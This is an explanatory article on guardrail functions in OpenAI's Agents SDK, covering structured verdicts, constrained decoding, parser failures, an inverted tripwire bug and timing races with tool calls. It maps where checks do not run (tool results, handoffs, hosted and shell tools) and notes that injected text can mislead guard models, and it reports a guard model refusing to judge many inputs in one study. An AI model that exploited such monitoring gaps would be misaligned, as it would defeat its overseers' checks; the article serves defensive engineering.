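# Guardrail functions that call a model: structured verdicts, timing and failure

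## What is a guardrail function that calls a model?

A guardrail function is code that runs beside an AI agent, checks the agent's input or output, and reports whether the run may continue. The simplest ones search the text for forbidden words. Others call a second language model, usually smaller and cheaper than the agent's own. They ask it a question, such as whether the user wants help with homework, and convert the answer into a true-or-false signal. If the signal is true, the software stops the agent.

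An agent here means a large language model (the kind of text-generating program that powers OpenAI's ChatGPT) together with its instructions and a set of tools. A tool is an ordinary function in a program, such as one that looks up an order, sends an email or issues a refund. OpenAI explains in *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) that the model outputs the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, and the developer's own application executes the call. So a developer can always put a check between the model's output and the action.

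A shop has a customer-support agent with a tool called `cancel_order`. When a customer writes "Cancel order 123", the model outputs a call to `cancel_order` for that order, and the shop's software cancels it. The cancellation is a side effect, meaning a change outside the conversation that stopping the run does not undo. If a student pastes an algebra problem into the same chat, the model can solve it, and the shop pays for the answer. OpenAI's *ガードレール* ("Guardrails"), the Japanese edition of a Python guide to its agent library, uses this second case to motivate guardrails. Because a very capable model is slow and expensive, the guide recommends having a quick, cheap model check the request too and stop the expensive one if somebody is misusing it.

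A separate guardrail model answers one narrow question, and the shop can test it on that question alone. The shop can also write "do not help with homework" into the support agent's own instructions, and probably should, but the main agent would refuse in prose, which the surrounding program can't easily count or act on. By the time that refusal arrives, the shop has already paid for the expensive model to process the conversation, and an agent with tools may have done something before refusing.

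### One request through the homework guardrail

OpenAI's Agents SDK (software development kit) is an open-source library for building agents in Python or TypeScript. The Python code below condenses the sample in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, with shorter names, no import lines, and the `cancel_order` tool from another sample on the same page.

```python
class HomeworkVerdict(BaseModel):
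    is_math_homework: bool
    reasoning: str

checker = Agent(
    name="Homework check",
    instructions="Detect requests for math homework help.",
    output_type=HomeworkVerdict,
)

@input_guardrail(run_in_parallel=False)
async def homework_guardrail(ctx, agent, input):
    result = await Runner.run(checker, input, context=ctx.context)
    verdict = result.final_output
    return GuardrailFunctionOutput(
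        output_info=verdict,
        tripwire_triggered=verdict.is_math_homework,
    )

support = Agent(
    name="Customer support",
    instructions="Help customers with support questions.",
    tools=[cancel_order],
    input_guardrails=[homework_guardrail],
)

try:
    await Runner.run(support, "Can you solve 2x + 3 = 11 for me?")
except InputGuardrailTripwireTriggered:
    print("Guardrail blocked the request.")
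```

The class at the top, `HomeworkVerdict`, declares that the answer has one true-or-false field and one line of text for the reason. An answer in a fixed form like this is a structured verdict. Below it, `checker` is a complete agent with a one-sentence instruction and no tools. Its `output_type` ties its answer to the declared form so that later code can read a field by name. The model behind `checker` is the guardrail model. OpenAI's sample names no model for either agent, so both use the SDK's default. A developer who wants the cheap check that the guides recommend has to choose a smaller model for `checker`.

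The `@input_guardrail` line registers the function below it as a check on input. Its setting `run_in_parallel=False` makes the main agent wait for the verdict. Without that setting, the check and the main agent start together.

The guardrail function receives three arguments. `ctx` carries any data the application passes along, `agent` is the agent being protected, and `input` is the same input the main agent gets, either a string or a list of conversation items. The function then calls `Runner.run` on `checker`. The runner is the part of the SDK that drives an agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines a run as a loop that calls the model repeatedly until it reaches an exit condition, such as a reply with no tool call. `checker` has no tools, so its loop should normally end after one call.

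The function returns the model's verdict in two fields. `output_info` holds the whole verdict, including the reason, for the developer's use, and the SDK doesn't act on it. The SDK acts on `tripwire_triggered`. The developer writes the line that sets this field, and the library doesn't check that the line makes sense.

The runner wraps this result and the guardrail's name in an `InputGuardrailResult` object, then checks the tripwire. If it is true, the runner raises `InputGuardrailTripwireTriggered`, an exception that interrupts the program's normal flow and passes control to code that handles the problem. Here, the `except` line at the bottom catches it. Without that line, the exception travels upward until something else catches it or the request fails, and the student (or a wrongly blocked customer) probably sees an error page. The SDK doesn't write a refusal message, so any text the user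 reads after a block comes from the shop.

For the algebra question, a correct verdict sets `is_math_homework` to true, the tripwire triggers, and the support agent never starts. For "Cancel order 123", a correct verdict sets the field to false, the runner goes on to the main agent, and the cancellation proceeds as before. OpenAI's own version of `cancel_order` has a flag that holds every call until a person approves it, so the cancellation would pause once more at that point.

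A tripwire can flag something other than misuse. In the same practical guide, OpenAI builds a guardrail with an identical structure. Its second agent looks for customers who are about to leave, and the guardrail trips when a customer says they might cancel their subscription. Presumably no business wants to refuse that customer. The exception is only a signal, and the code that catches it could bring in a human instead.

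### Where input, output and tool guardrails run

The homework check is an input guardrail, one of three kinds of guardrail in the SDK. The three kinds differ mainly in where they run, and they run in fewer places than their names suggest.

An input guardrail runs on the initial user input, and only when its agent is the first in the workflow. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the TypeScript guide, explains that this is because input guardrails are meant to check what the user sends. Text that enters later as a tool result, such as a web page or a customer's old order notes, never passes through them.

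An output guardrail runs on the final answer, and only for the agent that produces it. The sample version passes the support agent's reply to a second agent that checks it for any mathematics. According to OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of the TypeScript guide, the TypeScript function now also receives the raw model response and the items the agent generated during the turn, for cases where the reply alone isn't enough to decide. Because the guardrail still runs at the end, it can keep a bad reply from reaching the customer but can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as cancelling an order.

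A tool guardrail belongs to a tool instead of an agent, and runs every time an agent calls that tool. It can check the arguments before the call or the result afterward. It can let the call through, raise a tripwire, or, more gently, reject the content with a message, in which case the SDK skips the call (or replaces the result) and the run continues. OpenAI's samples search the arguments and the result for the opening characters of a secret key, using a plain string match instead of a model. For the support agent, a check in front of `cancel_order` could compare the order number with the logged-in customer's orders. A model could not tell from the customer's message alone whether the order belongs to them.

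Tool guardrails cover only function tools, which a developer writes and registers with the SDK. *Guardrails*, an unofficial English copy of the Python guide, lists the exceptions, which are hosted tools (web search, file search, the code interpreter, image generation and remote tools that OpenAI's servers call) and the built-in tools that control a computer, run shell commands or edit files. This is a significant gap because a shell command can do far more damage than a cancelled order, and a developer who gives an agent a shell has to protect it some other way.

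### What a handoff leaves unchecked

The rule about first and last agents is harmless when there is only one agent, but it starts to matter with a handoff, in which one agent passes the conversation to another and drops out. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* gives the standard example of a triage agent that reads each request and transfers it to a billing or refund agent. Suppose the shop has a triage agent at the front and an order agent that can call `cancel_order`. A customer asks to cancel an order, and the order agent looks something up on the web before it acts.

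| Step | Guardrails that run |
|---|---|
| The customer's message reaches the triage agent | The triage agent's input guardrails |
| The triage agent hands the conversation to the order agent | None; tool guardrails do not apply to handoffs |
| The order agent starts work | None; its own input guardrails run only if it is first |
| The order agent uses hosted web search | None |
| The order agent calls `cancel_order` | Tool guardrails on `cancel_order`, if the developer attached any |
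| The order agent writes the final answer | The order agent's output guardrails; the triage agent's do not run |

A homework guardrail on the order agent would never run for customers who come in through triage, because the order agent isn't the first agent in the run. A developer could easily put it there because that agent has the dangerous tool. Which agent comes first can also change from one message to the next. If the order agent answered the customer's first message, the application may start a new run with it for the second, and then its input guardrails apply and the triage agent's don't. The safe course is to attach the check to every agent that can start a run.

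Another way to combine agents is to have a manager agent keep control and call specialists as tools. The manager is both the first and the last agent, so its input and output guardrails run, but they don't check what the specialists do in between. OpenAI notes that the SDK method that turns an agent into a tool has no direct option for tool guardrails either. In *Guardrails and human review*, it advises putting the validation for these workflows next to the tool that creates the side effect. Human approval is also attached to the tool, so the pause on `cancel_order` still works after a handoff, or when the tool belongs to a specialist that a manager has called.

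### Keyword rules and trained classifiers

The SDK doesn't require a guardrail function to call a model. AI Singapore's *Hands-On with Agents SDK* (2025) explains that the function can also be a programmed rule, such as a regular expression (a pattern that matches strings of characters), with the model reserved for checks that need reasoning.

A guardrail based on a fixed rule can miss messages it should block and block messages it should allow. A rule that blocks the word "homework" lets through "Can you solve 2x + 3 = 11 for me?" but blocks a parent who wants to cancel an order for a homework planner. A rule that looks for equations catches the first message but may also catch a customer who writes that 2 boxes + 3 boxes = 5 boxes and only four arrived. A developer can patch each of these cases, but the patches pile up. Still, a rule is fast, costs almost nothing to run, and gives the same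 answer every time for a reason anyone can read in the code. That is enough for some threats, and OpenAI recommends rules for prohibited terms, overlong inputs and known patterns of attack on databases.

When it works well, a guardrail model judges a message by its meaning. Its policy is written in plain language, a single sentence in the sample, so a developer who also wants to forbid essay-writing can add a few words and have a new guardrail the same afternoon. However, each check requires a model call, and the guardrail needs testing because developers can't predict from the policy alone how the model will treat the parent with the planner. It is also unclear from the policy whether a customer who asks for help working out a percentage discount is doing math homework, so the outcome depends on how the model interprets it.

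The third option is a classifier trained for one policy. This is a model, often a small one, that has learned from labelled examples to sort messages into permitted and forbidden. It can learn distinctions that are hard to put into an instruction, provided the examples contain them, and a small one can be very fast. But somebody has to collect and label the examples, including plenty of innocent messages that resemble forbidden ones, and repeat some of that work when the policy changes. Ready-made classifiers avoid this work only where their categories fit the policy. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, flags hate speech, harassment and violence, so it wouldn't flag a request to solve for *x*.

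The guardrail model seems the natural starting point for a shop that wants to keep students out of its chat window, mainly because the shop has no labelled examples yet. The shop can also combine methods. A diagram in OpenAI's practical guide shows several in front of a refund agent: a small general model that checks relevance, a fine-tuned copy of the same model that labels input safe or unsafe, the moderation service, and a layer of plain rules. OpenAI says a single guardrail is unlikely to protect an agent well enough, and recommends using guardrails alongside ordinary security measures such as authentication and access control.

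### Where the pattern came from

The idea is slightly older than the SDK. In 2023, NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for placing programmable checks around a chatbot, and Meta released Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to label users' messages and a chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe. OpenAI announced the Agents SDK on March 11, 2025, in *New tools for building agents* (2025), as the successor to an experimental library called Swarm. Guardrails were one of its four main features, along with agents, handoffs and tracing (a record of what each agent did). The check thus became a standard part of a widely promoted library, and developers can add it with a few lines of code.

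On launch day, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote in *11th March 2025* that parts of the guardrail feature looked suspiciously like an attempt to solve AI security problems with more AI. This hardly matters for blocking homework requests, since a student who gets through costs the shop a few cents. It matters much more if the shop relies on the same mechanism to prevent a cancellation that nobody requested.

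### Four ways to fail

Even with the code right and the guardrail on the right agent, the function can let the shop down in four ways.

By default, the SDK starts the guardrail and the main agent together, so the agent may already have called `cancel_order` by the time the guardrail returns its verdict and the tripwire stops the agent.

A guardrail function may get no verdict because its model is down, is slow, or returns something the program can't read. The application then needs a rule for what to do. OpenAI's Guardrails library, a separate product, lets the request through by default when a check fails to execute.

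The verdict can be wrong. A miss lets the algebra problem in, and a false alarm turns away the parent with the planner.

The guardrail model is also a language model and reads the same input as the agent it protects, so text that misleads the agent may mislead the guardrail model too.

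## How does the guardrail model's answer become a decision?

The guardrail model produces text, but the runner needs a single true or false. The homework guardrail produces that value in five steps. The developer writes a schema, the model generates an answer, the software parses the answer and then validates it, and one line of the developer's code sets the tripwire. A mistake in any step can cause the guardrail to make the wrong decision without an error message.

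A schema is a formal description of the answer's shape. The SDK derives it from the `HomeworkVerdict` class and sends it to the model along with the instruction and the customer's message. The model then writes something like this in JSON, a plain-text notation for data with named fields:

```json
{"is_math_homework": true, "reasoning": "The user asks to solve an equation."}
```

The program receives the model's answer as a string of characters. Parsing turns the string into an object with fields, and fails if, for example, the closing brace is missing. Validation then checks the object against the schema. Both fields must be present, and the first must hold a true-or-false value, not the string "false". Python treats any non-empty string as true, so a program that skipped this check could treat "false" as true and block a customer.

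After that, the line `tripwire_triggered=verdict.is_math_homework` determines what happens to the customer.

### How constrained decoding works

A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt, which works well with some models and badly with others. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON somewhere in their replies, but only a few consistently returned nothing else. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, left out closing brackets or put stray spaces in the field names. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment tasks, MiniMax-M3 returned parseable JSON in 298 of 872 replies (34%), while the other systems did so in about 98% or more.

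Constrained decoding removes most of this trouble. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows. The provider, as *ExtractBench* (2026) explains, compiles the schema into a grammar that restricts which tokens may come next. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add to one:

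```
new probability = old probability / F    for a permitted token
new probability = 0                      for any other token
F = the sum of the old probabilities of all permitted tokens
```

Once the model has written `{"is_math_homework":`, the grammar leaves it little choice except `true` or `false`. It can't answer "Well, that depends."

F measures how much the constraint has changed the model's behaviour. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) credits Reddy and colleagues with the result that this probability mass governs the distortion. Suppose that, without the constraint, a model asked for a one-word verdict would start a refusal with probability 0.90, write "true" with probability 0.06 and write "false" with probability 0.04. F is then 0.10, and after rescaling the model writes "true" with probability 0.6 and "false" with probability 0.4. The program receives a valid verdict, with no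 sign that the model would probably have started a refusal without the constraint.

Providers also support only part of the JSON Schema standard, and *ExtractBench* found that a 369-field schema for company filings never produced valid output. A schema with two fields shouldn't have that problem. Model size might matter more, since people choose small models for guardrails. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, producing the format can be a substantial part of the task and can interfere with working out the answer. *Repair, Not Improvement* reports that *The Constraint Tax* found strict schemas made every output valid at this size, while accuracy fell. Anyone running a tiny guardrail model on their own machine should therefore compare its verdicts with and without the schema constraint.

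### What a valid format cannot prevent

The guardrail model may refuse to judge a message, because it has also had safety training and may refuse the same messages as the main agent. If its output isn't constrained to a schema, the program then receives a refusal where it expected JSON. With a schema, the model may write the refusal in the text field but must still fill in `true` or `false`.

Refusals can be common, and more common for some kinds of input than others. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) presents a screening system for genome-editing plans and compares it with language models that judged protein sequences. The test set held 100 harmless sequences and 100 safe stand-ins for toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to judge 71 of the stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences. It flagged 11 of the 29 stand-ins it did judge and raised no false alarms. Counting every refusal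 as a warning would have caught 82 of the 100 stand-ins and wrongly flagged 18 of the 100 harmless sequences. A refusal therefore carries some information about the input, which a program loses if it treats refusals as random technical faults. Algebra problems are unlikely to provoke many refusals, but a guardrail against dangerous requests will get them on the inputs where it most needs a verdict.

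The reply may also be cut off at the token limit, the maximum length set by the developer or provider. The grammar only ensures that each token is a legal continuation of the ones before it, so the model can still run out of tokens before the closing brace. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used two models as judges and asked for a verdict at the end of a written explanation. About 24% of one judge's replies had no readable verdict because its reasoning and explanation together exceeded 4,096 tokens, which cut off the end. Switching to constrained decoding, with the explanation still first, reduced the failures to about zero. The grammar doesn't raise the token limit, so the improvement may come from shorter explanations inside the JSON field. A developer can get some of the same protection by asking for an explanation of one short sentence.

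A very low token limit can also cause failures, even though a verdict is only a word or two. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity benchmark that limited output to five tokens. Microsoft's Azure service requires a limit of at least 16 tokens for GPT-5.4, so all 2,189 requests failed. The scoring program searched the error messages for answer letters and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the same model scored 81.4%.

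An answer can also be valid but wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how a schema affects tool calls, where a model has to name the right function and give it the right arguments. For Qwen3-8B, constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. Some answers had already been right but in a form the program couldn't read, and the schema made them readable. Constrained decoding didn't improve correctness for the Llama and Mistral models, which already produced valid calls every time.

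The audit by Berriche and colleagues gives a sense of how reliably a model can return verdicts in a requested format. They used GPT-5.4 to grade the answers of ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which took 486,620 calls. The prompt asked for a JSON object with the extracted answer, a verdict of correct or incorrect, and a one-sentence justification. The grader returned valid JSON in 100.0% of calls on multiple-choice questions and 99.99% on open-ended ones. People checked a random sample of 80 verdicts and agreed with all of them, then checked 120 cases picked for difficulty and found seven errors. In some of these, the grader had given credit for an answer that the tested model never committed to.

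The 120 cases were deliberately hard, so the seven errors don't show the grader's overall error rate. But checking only for broken JSON would have found almost nothing wrong in nearly half a million calls, and it would have missed all seven errors. Grading an answer against a known solution is also easier than deciding whether a percentage discount counts as math homework.

### A true-or-false field, a category or a probability

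The homework guardrail uses a true-or-false field, which is the easiest verdict to act on. But the model has to answer true or false even for a borderline request, such as "Can you help me work out 15% off for my daughter's school project?" If it answers true, the program can't tell from that answer whether the request was borderline or a plain request to solve an equation.

A category gives the model more choices, such as `support`, `homework` and `unclear`, and the schema should list them. If the schema only requires some text, the model may write "Homework" or "school work", and code that looks for `homework` will miss both. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) distinguishes format constraints, which fix only the form of the output, from validity constraints, which also build the possible answers into the schema.

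Someone still has to decide how the shop handles an `unclear` verdict. *SCARVA* (2026), a study of models that analyse security flaws in software components, has a middle verdict called "potentially affected". It reports its results under three policies, which count that verdict as affected, count it as not affected, or leave those cases out. The shop can choose between equivalents of the first two, but it can't leave a case out because a customer is waiting for a reply. For homework requests, it would probably let `unclear` through, since a wrong guess costs a few cents. A guardrail in front of `cancel_order` might send the same verdict to a person. Using a category lets the shop make this choice in its code, where a developer can see it and change it without rewriting the prompt.

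A probability lets the shop set its own cutoff. There are two ways to get one. The simpler is to ask the model to write a score, as in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), where one version of the prompt asks for a whole number from 0 to 10. The model generates this number like any other text, and an 8 doesn't necessarily mean the model is right 80% of the time.

The other way is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible verdict words. If a guard answers "safe" or "unsafe", the program can calculate

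```
score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))
```

and stop the request when the score passes a threshold. This needs access to the model's token probabilities, and the program has to read them at the right place.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, counted a prompt as blocked by Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard, two open safety classifiers, when the "unsafe" label had a higher probability than "safe", which amounts to a threshold of one half. Their program initially read these probabilities at the first token of the answer. One of the guards, however, writes two line breaks before its verdict, so both labels had probabilities close to zero at that position. Comparing them gave a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything.

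The fix was to read the verdict at the position where the guard writes it. Zhang and colleagues also report the total probability of the two labels at that position. This total is the F from the formula for constrained decoding, with the two labels as the permitted tokens. A total close to one means the model was choosing between "safe" and "unsafe". They treat a total well below one as a format failure. Anyone who uses token probabilities should add this check, because it takes almost no extra work and the score alone doesn't distinguish a real verdict from a format failure.

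Even a correctly read score may be a poor guide to how sure the shop should be of a verdict. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026), which uses a model to compare steps of reasoning, warns that the model's verdict scores are not calibrated probabilities. If they were, about 80% of the verdicts with a score of 0.8 would be right. The shop therefore needs labelled examples to choose a threshold.

### Does it matter whether the reason comes first?

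Most language models write from left to right, so each token can depend only on the tokens before it. If the model writes the verdict `true` first, the reason that follows can explain the verdict but can't change it. Putting the reason first gives the model a chance to identify that the "problem" is about missing boxes before it writes the verdict.

OpenAI's samples differ on whether the verdict or the reasoning comes first. The Python class puts the verdict first, as does the input guardrail's schema in OpenAI's TypeScript guide. The output guardrail's schema in the same guide starts with the reasoning. The guide doesn't explain the difference.

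The evidence is mixed on whether a guard model does better when it reasons before giving its label. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained two versions of a safety guard on the same base model and data, one to reason first and the other to give the label directly. The version that reasoned did better, especially on harder benchmarks.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) also held the model and data fixed but came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Its guards reached top accuracy without reasoning, and it argues that the verdict is settled before the model writes its reasons. It suggests that researchers may never have properly established that reasoning helps with moderation, or that current benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit. The second explanation would fit the 2025 result, where reasoning helped most on the harder tests.

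*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) instead had a guard write its reasoning five times for the same input, with some randomness, and found that the verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases. The paper takes this as a sign that the reasoning may be largely an afterthought. But the verdicts could also agree because the reasoning reliably leads to the same answer, as it does when a person works out 17 times 24 five times. The direct comparisons between guards with and without reasoning are better evidence.

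*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested how field order affects fact checking. Three models of about 8 billion parameters gave their verdict either before or after the justification, and the order made very little difference. The paper suggests that true-or-false fact checking is simple enough for the models to decide immediately.

Most messages to a shop are simpler still. Neither "Cancel order 123" nor a pasted algebra problem needs deliberation, so field order probably matters little for most traffic, though it may matter for the discount and the homework planner. None of these studies tested the shop's setup, a general-purpose model with a one-sentence policy. Trying the other order only requires swapping two lines in `HomeworkVerdict`, so it makes sense to test both on a few dozen borderline messages.

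Where accuracy doesn't settle whether a guardrail model should reason before giving its verdict, two side effects might. A verdict at the end gets cut off when the reply is too long. Reasoning first can also make a probability score less useful, because a model that has just argued for an answer tends to be nearly certain of it. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* found that the reasoning guard's confidence moved toward the extremes, and that at a strict limit on false alarms it caught far fewer forbidden inputs than a guard that gave only a label. A team that wants an adjustable threshold therefore has some reason to leave the explanation out or put it after the verdict.

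Whichever order it picks, the shop should be careful not to assume that the reason shows how the model reached its verdict. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a guard that outputs a safe-or-unsafe label, then the categories violated, then a critique, and calls the critique an intermediate representation of the decision process. If the model writes the parts in that order, the critique can't be a step toward the label or the categories, because both are already written. The critique may still help a developer spot a misunderstanding, such as a guardrail model treating every number as homework.

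### When the parser has to guess

If the provider offers no constrained decoding, or the constraint fails, the program may receive a reply that contains a verdict but isn't valid JSON. A strict parser rejects such replies, which can discard many usable verdicts. In *EHR-Bench*, the JSON parser couldn't decode 574 of MiniMax-M3's 872 replies, but a plain text search found exactly one verdict in each of the 872. About 70% of the 872 verdicts were right.

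A lenient parser tries to recover the verdict, usually through a series of fallbacks. The one in *SLMJury* (2026) has six levels. It looks first for a verdict in a special box, then in bold type, then after a label such as "verdict:". The last level takes the final appearance of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. If that fails, the verdict is undefined. Each level recovers more answers but is a little more likely to pick up a word that the model never meant as its verdict. An extreme example is GPT-5.4's score of 0.3%, which came from parsing its error messages as verdicts.

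Ali and colleagues' parser first checks replies that have no opening brace for phrases such as "I cannot help", and records any that contain one as refusals. Otherwise it tries to read the verdict from JSON. If that fails, it searches the text for the words "refuse", "flag" and "allow", in that order, and takes the first one it finds. If it finds none of them, the verdict is null.

This parser's keyword search leans toward blocking, since it reads a reply like "I see no reason to refuse this, so allow it" as "refuse". A null verdict has the opposite effect in the experiment with the protein sequences, where Ali and colleagues count it as no warning. An unreadable answer is therefore a miss for a toxin stand-in and a success for a harmless sequence, which they acknowledge is lenient. In another experiment, on whether instructions hidden in a plan could change a verdict, they drop a case if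 the model gave no readable verdict on the original plan. That removed all six cases for one model, DeepSeek-v4-flash. The results file still lists its rate of changed verdicts as 0.0, though Ali and colleagues explain that this zero is not a measurement.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, uses the opposite default, counting every response that the judge doesn't label safe and coherent as a failure, including those labelled "unknown". Either default is acceptable in a study that states it. In a running guardrail, the default determines whether a customer gets through, and a developer can set it by accident.

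A reasonable parser for the shop would have far fewer than six levels. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) accepts a verdict from free text only if exactly one verdict name appears there, and otherwise records the answer as ambiguous. That study never needed the fallback, because all 9,060 stored verdicts came from the JSON field. *Beyond Answer Voting* is stricter. It requires the JSON to come at the end, rejects objects that give the same field twice, ignores any verdict inside the model's private reasoning, and treats a cut-off answer as undecided. With a modern model and a two-field schema, a strict parser should lose very few verdicts. It is more important to keep "no verdict" as a separate value up to the line that sets the tripwire.

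### A guardrail that stops everyone except the students

That last line is ordinary code, and OpenAI itself got it wrong. In a copy of its TypeScript guide from March 19, 2026, the homework guardrail sets the tripwire like this:

```typescript
tripwireTriggered: result.finalOutput?.isMathHomework === false
```

The expression `=== false` is true when the field is exactly false, so the tripwire goes off when the message is *not* math homework. If a customer writes "Cancel order 123", the model correctly returns false and the runner stops the request. The model also correctly returns true for an equation pasted in by a student, but that message goes through to the support agent.

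Running the guide's sample program would reveal the mistake. The program sends the message "Hello, can you help me solve for x: 2x + 3 = 11?", which the guardrail is supposed to stop. Given a correct verdict, the program would print "Guardrail didn't trip - this is unexpected".

Nothing earlier in the chain can catch this error, because the schema is fine, the model's answer is valid and correct, and the line produces a proper true-or-false value. A more accurate guardrail model leads to more wrong decisions. If the model is right about 98 messages in 100, the guardrail makes the wrong decision on those 98.

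A November 25, 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* has the same guardrail with `=== true`, which is correct. It is unclear whether OpenAI has also corrected the TypeScript guide, and code copied from it in March keeps the error until someone fixes it. The output guardrail in the March guide uses a third form, `?? false`, which keeps the model's answer if there is one and otherwise substitutes false. The table applies all three forms to the homework field.

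| Guardrail model's answer | `=== false` | `=== true` | `?? false` |
|---|---|---|---|
| true (homework) | Lets it through | Stops it | Stops it |
| false (not homework) | Stops it | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| missing | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through |

The bottom row covers a run that produces no final output. In that case, the question mark in `finalOutput?.` makes the field `undefined` instead of letting the program raise an error. Because `undefined` is neither true nor false, both comparisons give false, and `?? false` gives false by design. In all three versions, the tripwire does not trigger and the request goes through, just as it would if the model had read the message and approved it.

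Letting the message through when the answer is missing may well be what the shop wants for a homework check, but probably not for a check that protects `cancel_order`. The form `!== false`, which differs from the mistaken line by one character, would stop the message if it is homework or if the answer is missing, and would let an ordinary support request through. In the Python version, reading `verdict.is_math_homework` when `verdict` is empty raises an ordinary Python error. The shop's `except` line for tripwires doesn't catch that error, so the customer's request fails.

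A developer can test this line without calling a model by feeding it three made-up answers: true, false and nothing. The first two catch the inverted comparison. To test the third, the developer has to decide what should happen when no verdict arrives.

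## Should the agent wait for the verdict?

With the `run_in_parallel` setting, the shop can either start the guardrail and the main agent together (parallel execution) or make the agent wait for the verdict (blocking execution). Parallel execution gets the customer a reply sooner, but an order could be cancelled before the verdict arrives. Blocking execution removes that risk but makes every customer wait for the check, including the great majority who never ask about algebra.

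### How a program does two things at once

When a program calls a model, it sends text to another company's computers. An ordinary program waits for the reply before doing anything else, while an asynchronous program works on another job and returns to the first when its reply arrives.

The Python documentation page *Coroutines and Tasks* gives an example of two jobs, one that waits 1 second and one that waits 2. They take 3 seconds when run one after the other but 2 when run concurrently, because the shorter wait happens during the longer one.

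Python calls a job that runs alongside others in this way a task. The word `await` in the homework guardrail's code marks a point where a task may have to wait and the program can switch to another. Between two such points, no other task runs. The program therefore runs only one task at a time, but the two models run simultaneously because they are on the provider's machines.

### One request on two timelines

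Suppose a customer writes "Cancel order 123, and can you also solve 2x + 3 = 11 for me?" The guardrail should trip because the message asks for help with math, but the cancellation is an ordinary request that the main agent can act on immediately. Say the guardrail needs 0.8 seconds to return its verdict, the main agent needs 0.6 seconds to produce a call to `cancel_order`, and the shop doesn't require a person to approve that call.

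```
PARALLEL
seconds     0.0     0.2     0.4     0.6     0.8
guardrail   ================================| true: the run stops
main agent  ========================| cancel_order: the order is gone

BLOCKING
seconds     0.0     0.2     0.4     0.6     0.8
guardrail   ================================| true: the run stops
main agent                                    (never starts)
```

On the parallel timeline, the runner raises the tripwire exception at 0.8 seconds and the shop's code shows a refusal, but the agent cancelled the order 0.2 seconds earlier. The customer reads that the shop can't help with this request and reasonably assumes that the order still stands. This customer wanted the cancellation, but if the guardrail were meant to catch people who try to trick the agent into cancelling orders, the same 0.2-second delay would make somebody lose an order they wanted to keep.

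Nothing malfunctioned here. The verdict was correct, the tripwire line was correct, and the runner stopped the run as soon as it could.

Whether the guardrail or the agent finishes first varies between requests, because both times depend on how busy the provider is. Using a small model for the guardrail helps it finish first, but a long explanation delays the tripwire, even when the true-or-false field comes first, because the guardrail function in the sample waits for the whole structured verdict. An agent that has to look up the order before cancelling it needs a second model call, which usually gives the guardrail enough time. A developer can therefore try the forbidden message ten times, see the guardrail finish first every time, and wrongly conclude that the arrangement is safe.

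### What cancelling a task can and cannot undo

Once the tripwire has triggered, the runner can at most cancel the main agent's task, which doesn't stop it immediately. According to Python's documentation, a cancelled task gets an error raised inside it "at the next opportunity", which in practice means the next point where it waits for something. The task then runs any clean-up code and ends.

The effect of stopping the agent depends on how far the task has got. If the model is still writing its answer, the program stops reading the response and no tool runs, though the shop probably pays for the tokens already generated. If the model has asked for `cancel_order` but the function hasn't started, it never runs. If the function has already sent its request to the shop's order system, the program stops waiting for the reply, but the order system continues processing the request. The program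 then has no result showing whether the order still exists. That can be worse than a confirmed cancellation, because the shop has to look up the order before it can tell the customer what happened.

Stopping a tool halfway can also do damage. Suppose `cancel_order` cancels the order, waits for a confirmation, and then issues a refund. If a tripwire stops the tool between the cancellation and the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. Python's `shield` function lets an inner job continue when the task around it stops. A developer could use it to keep the two steps together, deliberately making the tool harder to stop.

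Tools written as ordinary functions, without `async`, are harder to stop. Since version 0.8.0, the Agents SDK has run them on worker threads, which are separate lines of execution within the program, according to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*. They previously ran on the same thread as everything else, so a slow tool could keep the program from processing the guardrail's verdict. The program can now process the verdict while the tool runs, but it still can't stop the tool, because cancelling a task that waits for a thread leaves the thread running.

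The shop may be able to reinstate a cancelled order, but its own code has to do this as a new action, which can fail if another customer has since bought the last item. An email sent to a customer can't be taken back.

### How the Agents SDK came to offer both modes

If a Python program starts several tasks with the `gather` function and one of them raises an exception, the exception goes straight to the waiting code and the other tasks keep running. `TaskGroup`, a newer feature, cancels the remaining tasks. With `gather`, a tripwire exception can reach the shop's `except` line, and the shop can tell the customer that it has blocked the request while the agent keeps running in the background.

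Users of the Agents SDK reported a very similar problem in 2025. In issue 991 on the project's public bug tracker, *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, adeelmc described an agent running on version 0.1.0. The guardrail tripped and raised the right exception, but OpenAI's record of the run showed tools executing afterward. adeelmc wanted the agent to stop immediately and call no tools. Issue 889 was a similar complaint.

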